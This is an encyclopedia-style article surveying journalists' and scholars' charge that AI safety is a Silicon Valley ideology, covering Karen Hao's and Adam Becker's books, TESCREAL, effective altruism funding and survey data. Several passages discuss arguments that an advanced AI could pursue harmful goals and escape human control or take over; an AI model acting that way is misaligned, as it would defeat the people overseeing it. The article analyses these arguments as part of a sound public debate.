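# Journalistic accounts of AI safety as a Silicon Valley ideology

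## The people described and the charge against them

Since 2023, a growing number of journalists and scholars have described AI safety as the ideology of a small, wealthy circle in and around Silicon Valley. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence under human control and preventing it from causing a catastrophe. The critics charge that fear of such a catastrophe is the creed of a narrow group, not a research finding. Two 2025 books, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, brought this charge to a wide readership. A series of articles repeated it after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026.

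Some versions of the charge are much harsher than others. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, wrote of an "AI cult" that aims to automate away human labour and replace democracy with oligarchy. The essay's main example is Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has told investors that machines surpassing human intellect are close. Many people in AI safety want to slow or stop work on such machines, so a charge that covers both them and Musk combines several different accusations.

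### The terms and the groups

Even the meaning of "AI safety" is disputed. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a broad definition that covers any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, and argue that it fits poorly with how people in the field talk. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) gives the narrower sense that the journalists usually have in mind, in which AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control of the world. On his account, bias, deepfakes, privacy, copyright and energy use belong to a neighbouring field, AI ethics. Much of the criticism of AI safety comes from that field.

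Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes the charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide dictatorship that never ends.

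Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Its early members gave heavily to causes such as malaria nets, and it later became a major source of money and staff for AI safety. The rationalists are a community of people who try to reason better. The community grew around the web forum LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and many of its members live in the San Francisco Bay Area. Longtermism is the philosophical view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

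A person can be a longtermist without joining either community, and can work on AI safety without being a longtermist or belonging to either one. Häggström reports that many AI safety researchers came to the field through effective altruism. He still accepts the longtermist case for their work, which is that there could be so many future people that preventing extinction outweighs almost everything else. But he has grown less keen on using it in public, because if advanced AI might kill everyone now alive within years, people can object without a theory about distant generations.

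Some of the best-known people who warn of catastrophe came to the concern from outside these groups. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton helped to invent deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Nitasha Tiku's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Washington Post, 2023) reports that Bengio signed a call for a pause in March 2023 and that Hinton left Google that May to speak about the danger. The worry is also older than these groups. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

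### Four claims in one charge

The critics make four separate claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the rest.

1. The belief works like a religious faith. It offers a paradise and an apocalypse, and its holders keep it whatever the evidence.
2. The believers are few and alike, and the same donors pay for their work.
3. Optimists and pessimists about AGI share one worldview. Both expect it soon and think that it will decide humanity's future, and they disagree only about the odds of disaster.
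4. The warnings serve the AI companies. They advertise the power of the product, draw attention away from the harm it does today, and invite rules that only the largest firms can meet.

These claims rely on different senses of the word "ideology". In the loose sense, an ideology is any shared set of beliefs about how the world works and what people should do, so liberalism and environmentalism both qualify. In the critical sense, familiar from Marx, it is a belief that persists because it serves the interests of the people who hold it or of those who pay them. The second and third claims require only the loose sense. The fourth requires something close to the critical sense, which is harder to prove because a critic has to show both that the belief serves such interests and that it persists for that reason.

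The charge of self-interest does not require that anyone lied. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* says predictions of doom were good publicity for Musk and for Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate and EA donor, but accepts that both men may have believed them. Ambition could explain some of the later recruits, but it hardly explains the earliest believers. Tiku cites a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the foundation Open Philanthropy, which says that a focus on AI risks brought little status or money when the foundation made them a priority in 2016. By 2023 the foundation was offering student organisers as much as $80,000 a year.

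The fourth claim's point about distraction can be measured, and Häggström cites two early attempts. Erich Grunewald tracked attention and resources for AI ethics through 2023, while extinction was in the headlines, and found that they rose. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns became more willing to support action on AI ethics. Häggström treats neither result as conclusive, since much else happened in 2023, but both count against the claim.

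### The argument from origins

All four claims rely on casting doubt on a belief by explaining why people hold it, without testing whether it is true. Philosophers have long distrusted this form of reasoning, which is sometimes a fallacy but can be sound.

Suppose a villager thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the well is polluted, and a neighbour tells her that it is. If she thinks he is nine times as likely to say this about a polluted well as about a clean one, her estimate should rise to one half. Then she learns that he sells bottled water and would have said the same about any well. His claim is no longer evidence, so she should return to one in ten. She should not drop to zero, because his motive has no bearing on whether the well is polluted. If a laboratory then finds arsenic in a sample, it no longer matters what he sells.

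The source of a belief matters when the belief rests on someone's word, as most readers' beliefs about AI risk do, since few can judge the technical work. If ten experts learned their view from one reading list and draw their salaries from one foundation, a reader should give their agreement less weight than that of ten independent experts. That is a fair use of the second claim, but it does not weaken reasons that anyone can examine. To refute the basic case for AI risk as Häggström lays it out, a critic has to dispute one of its three premises: people can build a machine far better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world; they can do so fairly soon; and unless its makers take care, it may pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

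Häggström also explains his opponents' views by their origins. He suggests that AI ethicists dismiss the risk of extinction partly because they habitually mock science fiction, and partly because a disaster that strikes everyone doesn't fit a politics centred on privileged and marginalised groups. He calls this speculation and offers it only after arguing that the risk is real. That is the right order, but his explanation depends on his earlier judgement that the ethicists' own arguments are weak. His evidence for that judgement is a debate he took part in, which he presents as typical.

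### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make the most ambitious argument from origins in this dispute. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the Truthdig conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they needed a shorthand because the same people belonged to several of these movements, and listing every affiliation had made their paper unmanageable. Transhumanism is the hope of remaking human beings through technology, and Extropianism is the organised movement that took up this hope around 1990. Singularitarianism is the expectation that a self-improving machine will soon outstrip humanity, and cosmism is the ambition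 to settle and re-engineer the cosmos.

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal First Monday in 2024. Jaiswal's (2025) summary lists four properties they find throughout the bundle: descent from twentieth-century eugenics through transhumanism, with overlapping membership today; a story of utopia and doom; discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ; and great influence, backed by billionaires' money. Gebru and Torres also argue that talk of safety lets companies pose as guardians of humanity while releasing unsafe products. They grant that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views.

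Brennan concedes part of this in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, an enthusiast for rapid AI development, share the premises that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon turn very strange, and that AI will do much to shape it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but would strike a medieval peasant as having much in common, such as the belief that citizens should elect their leaders. The acronym can help outsiders see such shared assumptions. But Brennan objects that Torres mistakes the premises of a debate for a creed that everyone in it accepts in full. An effective altruist, for example, may well worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

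The thesis seems weak on people who want to stop AGI development. In *TESCREAL*, a later summary, Torres says the movement believes humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while keeping it under control, but Yudkowsky, a central figure in the bundle, wants an indefinite halt. Häggström relates Torres's answer that the cautious will join the race as soon as they think the control problem is solved. This is a prediction, though Häggström admits that some present evidence supports it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a public warning about extinction in 2023 and kept racing. The descent from eugenics may explain some ugly attitudes, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could escape control.

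### The reporting of 2023 and 2024

Reporters looked at funding rather than the ideas that Gebru and Torres examined. Tiku found that Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing a supply of talent for AI safety, and that student groups had formed on about 20 campuses. One Stanford organiser planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Paul Edwards, a Stanford scholar of nuclear war and climate change, told Tiku that comments on shared forums were replacing expert review. That criticism has since become more common closer to the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions outside academia may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy,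 told Tiku in response that it had funded neglected work, much as it had funded work on pandemics before the coronavirus.

Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, October 2023) showed that Open Philanthropy's money also paid the salaries of advisers in Congress, through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The three senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, described the network's members as "so homogenous in their ideology". Critics feared that the network would push for licences that protect OpenAI and Anthropic, with which Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties.

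Levine said that the foundation had taken no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied screening applicants for their beliefs. Bordelon had found a 2022 document inviting candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also promised ideological diversity. Moskovitz pledged to give any profit from his Anthropic shares to philanthropy. Bordelon's evidence is strong on who paid whom but much weaker on motive, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June.

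The last of these early accounts is also the least accusatory. For the New Yorker's *Among the AI Doomsayers*, Andrew Marantz (2024) attended dinners with Bay Area researchers who shared houses, employers and sometimes partners. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, the foundation's head was engaged to an OpenAI employee. An employee of one organisation the foundation supported had asked about its conflict-of-interest policy and got a laugh. Yet the dinner guests argued over basic assumptions, and the host, the researcher Katja Grace, would say only that the chance of catastrophe was between 10 and 90 per cent. Marantz left open whether the scene was a delusional bubble. Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk, which published Brennan's essay, told him that the accelerationists' picture of her friends as pedantic nerds in the way of profit was fair, "but also not necessarily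 an argument proving us wrong".

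## Karen Hao's Empire of AI

Karen Hao, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, argues in *Empire of AI* that the leading AI companies behave like colonial empires. She says they take artists' work, poor countries' labour and local communities' land and water, and justify this with a civilizing mission. *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists* (Bellan, 2025) compares European empires' promise to save souls with AI companies' promise of AGI that will "benefit all humanity". *‘Empire of AI’ reflects on cutting edge of innovation* (2025), a review, quotes Hao's warning of a "modern-day colonial world order" led by OpenAI.

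In the Democracy Now! interview *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, Hao said that she objects to Silicon Valley's "scale-at-all-costs" approach rather than to all AI. Her counterexample was Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. The station asked its community whether it wanted a speech-recognition tool, collected a couple of hundred hours of donated recordings in a few days, and trained a model that worked. Unlike a project of that size, the companies' much larger projects need AGI to justify them, which is why a book about land, labour and water has a chapter on beliefs about AGI.

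Hao's sources are strongest on OpenAI, though her portrait of effective altruism covers thousands of people, most of whom have never worked there. She spent three days inside the company in 2019 and published a profile in 2020, which described secrecy and commercial ambition behind a public commitment to openness. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. According to the programme notes for The Diary Of CEO's *AI Whistleblower* (2026), she drew on 90 OpenAI employees. She also reported from places that writers on AI seldom visit. In *Decolonizing the Future*, Hendrix (2025) quotes the law professor Tim Wu, who praised the book as "a corrective to tech journalism that rarely leaves Silicon Valley".

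### "The perfect Silicon Valley ideology"

Chapter 10, *Gods and Demons*, opens in San Francisco, where Hao once worked at a start-up that threw away leftover free lunches while homeless people lived a few blocks from the office. She argues that a city used to overlooking such things was ready for effective altruism (EA), which she calls "the perfect Silicon Valley ideology". She says EA promises to improve the world through rigorous logic, prioritizes the far future over the present, and embraces "the principles of capitalism and libertarianism".

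Expected value is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Hao illustrates this logic with a 2013 paper by William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, on whether a graduate does more good by working for a charity or by getting rich and giving the money away. MacAskill supposed that the rich graduate could pay for two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would otherwise have joined. If working for the charity directly does one unit of good, the donations do 2 × 10 = 20. He also supposed that half of the one unit would have happened without the graduate, so the comparison is 20 to 0.5, and the donor does forty times as much good.

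MacAskill considered these estimates conservative, and Hao calls them arbitrary. The answer depends on them. If the better charities were only twice as cost-effective, the donor's advantage would fall from forty to eight.

EA's founders used similar reasoning to choose causes, looking for problems that were large, solvable and neglected. In 2018 MacAskill named three: global health, factory farming and existential risks such as rogue AI. Hao writes that existential risks qualify "no matter how improbable" under the longtermist argument about future people. By that reasoning, if extinction would prevent a million billion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it would count for as much as a million certain deaths.

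The case for AI safety does not have to rest on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, a method many people distrust because a large enough stake can justify almost anything. Katja Grace, the researcher who hosted Marantz's dinner, put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Ten per cent of the roughly eight billion people now alive is 800 million, so anyone who accepts her estimate has reason enough to act without counting future generations. The dispute is then about whether her estimate is right, which an expected-value calculation cannot settle.

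### The money

Hao next explains how a small philosophical movement became rich. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Moskovitz had set up with his wife, Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried said MacAskill had persuaded him over lunch to earn money to give away. In early 2022, Bankman-Fried announced the FTX Future Fund, which was to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion by the end of the year.

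According to Hao, funding for EA-backed safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. Her figures come from an EA member's estimates and Open Philanthropy's own data. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and he later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Transformer reports that the other large donor, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups working on "navigating transformative AI".

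These are large sums for a young research field, but the industry spends far more. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared beside President Trump to announce Stargate, an infrastructure project that was to cost $500 billion. That is 5,000 times what safety donors would give in a year at a rate of $100 million.

Hao writes that funding both strengthened and followed a growing belief that the leap from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's language models, had made the danger more urgent. She does not claim that money created the belief. The coronavirus pandemic also drew new members to EA, because the movement had long urged governments to prepare for one. In both cases people changed their minds after events, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that believers keep their faith regardless of the evidence.

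### A closed social world

Hao writes that newcomers were "quickly indoctrinated into a broader set of dogmas". They learned to talk about their "timelines", meaning how soon they expected AGI, and their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to catastrophe. Online forums urged them to take jobs at the leading AI companies. In Silicon Valley especially, EA people mostly worked, lived, partied and slept with one another. Hao argues that this closeness, combined with the tech industry's sexism, contributed to a growing number of allegations of sexual harassment and abuse.

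Survey figures support some of this picture. Of the 2,078 people who answered the latest survey of the movement, 68.8 per cent were men and 75 per cent were white. Almost 30 per cent of those who named a university had attended one of the world's 25 highest-ranked. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey 2024* that 34.4 per cent lived in the United States and 13.5 per cent in Britain. But only 5.7 per cent lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, slightly fewer than in London, and most lived outside the big hubs. The scene Hao describes therefore involves a small part of EA, though the part closest to the AI companies. Because there is no full list of members, nobody knows how representative the respondents are.

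The same survey partly conflicts with Hao's remark about capitalism and libertarianism. About 70 per cent of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 4.5 per cent on the right, and 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarians. People on the left can still accept capitalism, and a movement that advises graduates to get rich and donate plainly accepts large fortunes. Hao's remark is defensible if she means EA's methods, but she is wrong about the libertarianism if she means its members' politics.

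EA members and safety researchers are also different populations, although Hao moves freely between them in her chapter. In 2024, about 125 technical safety researchers and about 250 EA members outside that field answered matching surveys. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the researchers and by about two to one among the EA members. About 55 per cent of the researchers called themselves progressive, compared with 80 per cent of the EA members, and the two groups together included only six conservatives. Both samples were small and self-selected.

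These EA members expected their fellow members to rank AI risk among the most promising causes, but on average they themselves thought global health and animal welfare were more promising. Open Philanthropy's spending matched this mistaken guess better than the members' own views, so the donors' priorities are a poor guide to what ordinary members think. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) likewise reports that at least half of respondents wanted significant resources for each cause listed.

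In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give a more careful account of how the safety field holds together. They argue that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They study this community through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings on safety papers posted to the same forums. This student may meet the same few arguments at every stage and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

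They cover only this community, so they do not measure how much safety research outsiders do. Outsiders' share seems to be growing. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of those accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3 per cent at the two held by the summer of 2026. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. A language model sorted the papers using a broad definition of safety, and the search missed some links. The figures also exclude work posted only on forums, where the community is strongest. Even so, much of the field's growth has come from people outside the circle Hao describes.

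Transformer, a newsletter funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, has conceded much of the criticism without mentioning Hao. Its article on the field's insularity says that a "small, homogeneous community" leads much of society's preparation for advanced AI, and that the community's ideas therefore get too little scrutiny. One example is the fashion for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grant-makers.

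The article also gives innocent reasons for the closeness: safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade, government agencies showed little interest in funding their work, and academics in other fields marry one another too. These reasons are a better reply to the suggestion of a cult than to the worry about groupthink, which can take hold among well-meaning people. Because the newsletter depends on the field's largest donor, its criticism of the field deserves more weight than its defense of it.

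### Doomers and Boomers

EA's rise provoked a countermovement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which began largely as a joke at EA's expense and came to treat the fastest possible technological progress as a moral duty. Hao uses the two sides' nicknames, Doomers for those who fear that AGI will destroy humanity and Boomers for those who expect it to bring abundance. She ends the chapter by claiming that both were "preaching from the same bible".

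Hao thinks most of these preachers mean what they say. She told Democracy Now! that she calls the movements "quasi-religious" because there is no scientific evidence that anyone can build AGI, so confidence that it will arrive soon rests on belief. She recalled that one Boomer's eyes lit up as he described the perfect world AGI would bring, but he could not explain how it would feed the hungry.

Hao is more suspicious of the people in charge. In her account, Altman gave OpenAI a grand mission because he could not match Google's money or head start. She quotes a line from his blog in 2013: "the best way to build a religion is actually to build a company". On The Diary Of A CEO, she discussed the idea that whoever speeds up research with AI will become the superior civilisation. She said that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg "profit enormously off of this myth", and that internal documents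 showed companies encouraging it on purpose. Her evidence that AI leaders are calculating is therefore more about promises of power than warnings of doom. Warnings seem to have met more resistance inside OpenAI. A former researcher there told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be faced a "much, much lower bar" than discussion of its downsides.

Hao also says that neither camp can explain how its predicted future would come about. Yet in the same interview she explains the Doomers' reasoning. They think human intelligence is a kind of computation, so enough data and computing power will reproduce it. Machines could then share what they learn without error, while people constantly misunderstand one another, so machines would surpass humans. The Doomers add that no species has ever ruled over a superior one, and conclude that humans would lose control. This last step is weak, because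 people design AI systems and did not design rival species. But the argument is explicit enough for a critic to examine each step and say where it fails.

The camps have common roots. Arc recounts that Yudkowsky, now the best-known Doomer, declared in 1998 that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity". Two years later he founded an institute to help bring the Singularity about, and he decided only afterwards that AI threatened human survival.

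The two camps' work also overlapped. Hao reports that three of the foundations of OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects: code generation, training models on people's ratings of their answers, and the study of how models improve with size. Many Doomers felt that Altman had turned their research against its purpose. The projects' origins are Hao's best evidence that the safety movement helped build what it feared, and they would be evidence of this even if the two camps shared no beliefs.

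It is harder to show that the two camps share a "bible". Hao says both treat AGI as close to inevitable, but most of the safety researchers surveyed in 2024 did not expect it within five years, and anyone who campaigns to stop AGI must believe that people can stop it. She also says both fixate on the long term, but Häggström and others now base their case on the danger to people already alive.

She also says that both want to keep AI under their own control. That describes OpenAI and Anthropic quite well, but not Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build AGI. It is also an odd description of e/acc, whose followers want AI developed and adopted as fast as possible.

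On policy, some Doomers would halt AI development, while Boomers would speed it up. Hao places Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, between them, as someone who favours fast development and slow adoption. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critical essay by an outsider, describes the Doomer movement as a growing coalition against the development of AI.

People who change sides can face hostility. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that a prominent EA member publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding an AI start-up. He compares such reactions to the behaviour of a cult, which supports what Hao says about conformity. The insult also suggests that the person who made it did not see the two camps as part of the same religion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that "no single text" unites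 the safety community and that it has no standard argument for them to answer. As opponents of that community, they would have found it easier to argue against a central text, like a bible.

Some Doomers, including Hinton and Bengio, did not come from EA. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed both for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, along with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. A history of EA's donors and house parties cannot explain why such people are worried.

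Hao's claim that Doomers and Boomers are the same makes most sense from the point of view of the communities she visited. To people in Chile who are fighting a data centre, both may look like distant experts who did not ask for their opinion. But even there it matters which side wins, because a halt to ever-larger models would remove much of the reason for building more data centres.

### The dispute over water

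One of those Chilean campaigns led to a serious error in the book, though it bears on Hao's fact-checking and not on her account of AI safety. She wrote that a data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, pointed out that her figures implied each resident used only about 0.2 litres a day, too little to survive on.

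Hao and a Chilean colleague found that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, which understated the volume by a factor of 1,000. Hao (2025) published a correction that December, lowering the ratio from 1,045 to 1.045.

Masley also objected that Google's figure of 169 litres a second was the most its permit would allow. A Google site in Oregon with a similar limit used only about a fifth of it. Hao kept the maximum figure, describing it as what the data centre "could use". She argued that scientists do not agree on how much to discount such figures for an unbuilt data centre, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for instance, asked for 48 per cent more water for three data centres in Spain. Masley still disagreed with parts of her presentation but commended her for correcting the main errors.

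## Adam Becker's More Everything Forever and the comparison with religion

Most of what Hao reports about land, labour and water would still be true if AGI arrived next year, but Adam Becker's argument in *More Everything Forever* (2025) depends more on whether AGI arrives soon. Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, argues that the future Silicon Valley's billionaires promise is wildly implausible, and that nobody should want it anyway. While Hao investigated a company and the people it harms, Becker examines ideas, mainly by reading and interviewing their proponents and asking scientists whether the ideas make sense.

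Becker calls these ideas the "ideology of technological salvation". In a favourable review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) traces them to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. They imagined a machine smarter than people that would design a still smarter one, and so on, until the machines could abolish death and turn whole stars into resources for humanity. A machine with the wrong goals might use humanity as a resource instead.

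AGI, space settlement and escape from death are connected in this vision. People who live for ever in an economy that never stops growing will need more energy than Earth can supply, and they expect a superhuman machine to get it for them. Becker told Justin Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that if energy use grows by 3 per cent a year, it doubles about every 23 years. At that rate, people would be using all the energy on Earth within a couple of centuries and all the output of the sun about a thousand years later. Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?*, quotes the book's figure of 3,700 years for using up every star in the observable universe. The calculation shows that growth has to stop some day, but it puts no limit on what AI can do in the next few decades.

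Becker also denies that a superintelligence would solve humanity's worst problems. Altman has suggested asking one for cheap clean energy, a way to capture carbon, and the factories to capture it. Becker compares this to asking a genie for three wishes. He says the world already has most of the technology it needs to deal with climate change but lacks the political agreement to use it. That is a good reason not to wait for AGI, even if AGI is possible.

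Becker thinks the alarm about rogue AI depends on a confused picture of intelligence as a single quantity that gives its owner more power as it increases. He borrows the writer Maciej Cegłowski's example of Einstein, who could not reason an unwilling cat into a carrier and would have to use force. Cegłowski adds that intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation rather than contained in single minds. But people do get cats into carriers, with gloves, towels and help from a friend, and copies of a computer program could cooperate too.

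### The sums about the far future

Becker's best argument is that longtermists' conclusions depend on very small probabilities for which they have hardly any evidence. David Karpf, in *Book Review*, quotes Becker's complaint that longtermists may prefer a minuscule chance of 10⁵² future people to saving a billion people today.

Suppose a donor can either save a billion people for certain or pay for a project that has a tiny chance, p, of making those 10⁵² lives possible. The project's expected value is p × 10⁵² lives, which is more than a billion (10⁹) whenever p is above 10⁻⁴³. The project is worth a thousand times as much as saving the billion if p is 10⁻⁴⁰, but only a thousandth as much if p is 10⁻⁴⁶. The donor could not learn from any experiment or historical record which value of p is closer to the truth.

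The donor may not even know whether the project helps. Tushnet quotes the philosopher Brian Weatherson, one of Becker's sources, on the Seven Years' War, which is about as far in the past as the year 2300 is in the future. It affected almost every country, yet nobody can say whether it left them better or worse off. If the donor's project had a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of success and twice that chance of backfiring, the expected gain of 10¹² lives would become an expected loss of the same size.

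Becker also draws on the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that humanity will ever be safe enough to have so many descendants. Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If the risk stayed that high, humanity would survive about five centuries on average. For humanity to reach 10⁵² people, the risk has to fall almost to zero and stay there for an immense time. Longtermists often hope that a well-behaved AGI would keep the risk that low, which Thorstad finds speculative.

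Much of the case for AI safety still holds because, as Grace's estimate showed, it need not depend on tiny probabilities. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes MacAskill as putting the risk of an AI takeover at something like 1 to 40 per cent. That range is very wide, but even a 1 per cent risk would justify a large effort.

A donor who asks what the next $100 million for AI safety would achieve must again estimate small probabilities. If the money cut the risk of extinction by one in 10,000, it would save, on average, 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive, at $125 each. If it cut the risk by one in ten million, each life would cost $125,000, and a malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000 would be a far better buy. Becker is therefore right to distrust confident rankings of AI safety above malaria nets, even if the danger from AI is real.

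### An activist and a forum reviewer reply

In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025), the author and AI safety activist David Wood gives "three cheers" to Becker's portrait of the billionaires. He agrees that men such as Musk and Jeff Bezos overrate themselves outside their own fields and are naive about colonising other planets. But he says Becker attacks weak versions of the case for AI risk.

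In one example, Wood reads Becker as assuming that to build AGI, engineers would have to understand the human brain completely and copy it in detail, which is a long way off. Wood replies that engineers now grow AI systems more than they design them, since training gives the systems abilities nobody specified and requires no map of the brain. He is right about this, and the mistake makes AGI look much more distant than it may be. Even Farrell, who admires the book, says it is about the idea of AI and covers little of the working technology.

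Another example is the charge that AI alarm reduces all intelligence to a single number. Wood imagines chimpanzees reassuring themselves that they will stay in charge because no single measure captures every way in which humans outperform them. He says the danger depends on whether a system can predict, plan and learn well enough to escape human control. The analogy shows that the danger does not require a single scale of intelligence, but it leaves open the disputed question of whether AI will ever have the kind of advantage over people that people have over chimpanzees.

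A reviewer on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, made different complaints about the book's chapter on effective altruism. The reviewer is not a laboratory researcher either, rejects the labels "longtermist" and "utilitarian", and is probably not an effective altruist. Becker describes the movement's smart Oxford offices, rich donors and political ambitions, but says little about the malaria nets and cash transfers it has paid for. He also doesn't mention that MacAskill and Ord give away 30 to 50 per cent of their incomes. This is a serious omission in a portrait of the movement, though it is irrelevant to whether AGI is near.

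The reviewer's other complaint is about Becker's claim that Ord and MacAskill underrate climate change and are out of line with mainstream science. The reviewer followed Becker's footnotes and found a philosopher's book review and an article by Torres, who had consulted a number of climate researchers. Neither is a survey of the field or a summary of the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

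Some commenters partly defended Becker. One, who had spoken to people at the IPCC, thought it took a double standard to believe that climate experts worry less about existential risk than AI experts do. Another pointed out that existential risk includes a collapse from which industrial civilisation never recovers, so the existential risk from climate change could be far higher than the risk of extinction. Nobody in the discussion knew of a survey that had asked climate scientists for such probabilities. Without one, neither Becker nor the defenders of Ord and MacAskill can claim that the consensus is on their side.

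### How far the comparison with religion holds

Becker told Hendrix that the billionaires have "almost a religious faith", and Hao calls the movements "quasi-religious". In *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (The New York Times, 2025), Cade Metz described Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that belongs to the organisation behind LessWrong, as a temple. Rationalists meet there every Tuesday to discuss Yudkowsky's essays, "almost like a Bible study", and each December hundreds of people celebrate the winter solstice with songs about technology and the fate of the world. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, told Metz that religion is "text and story and ritual" and that all of it applies here.

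Some locals thought Metz was too gentle. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) criticized him for leaving out the Zizians, a breakaway group that looked more like a real cult than the Rationalists did.

The comparison with religion counts against the belief in AI risk only if the belief itself works like a religious one. Having songs, stories and rituals is not enough, since football supporters have them too. Critics point to four similarities: believers make prophecies, expect salvation or doom, see themselves as a chosen group, and hold views that no test could disprove.

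People who warn about AI do prophesy, in that they announce an enormous change and often give a date. An essay from the Social Science Research Council calls their apocalypse "no different than the ones of yesteryears". Centuries of failed prophecies are a good reason to start out sceptical. But nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy of extinction, so the record would contain only failed ones whatever the true level of danger. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School observes that religious and AI prophecies both tend to contain an "if": people will be spared if they repent, or if developers give AI the right values. Ordinary technical warnings are also conditional, such as an engineer's warning that a cracked bridge will fail if it isn't repaired.

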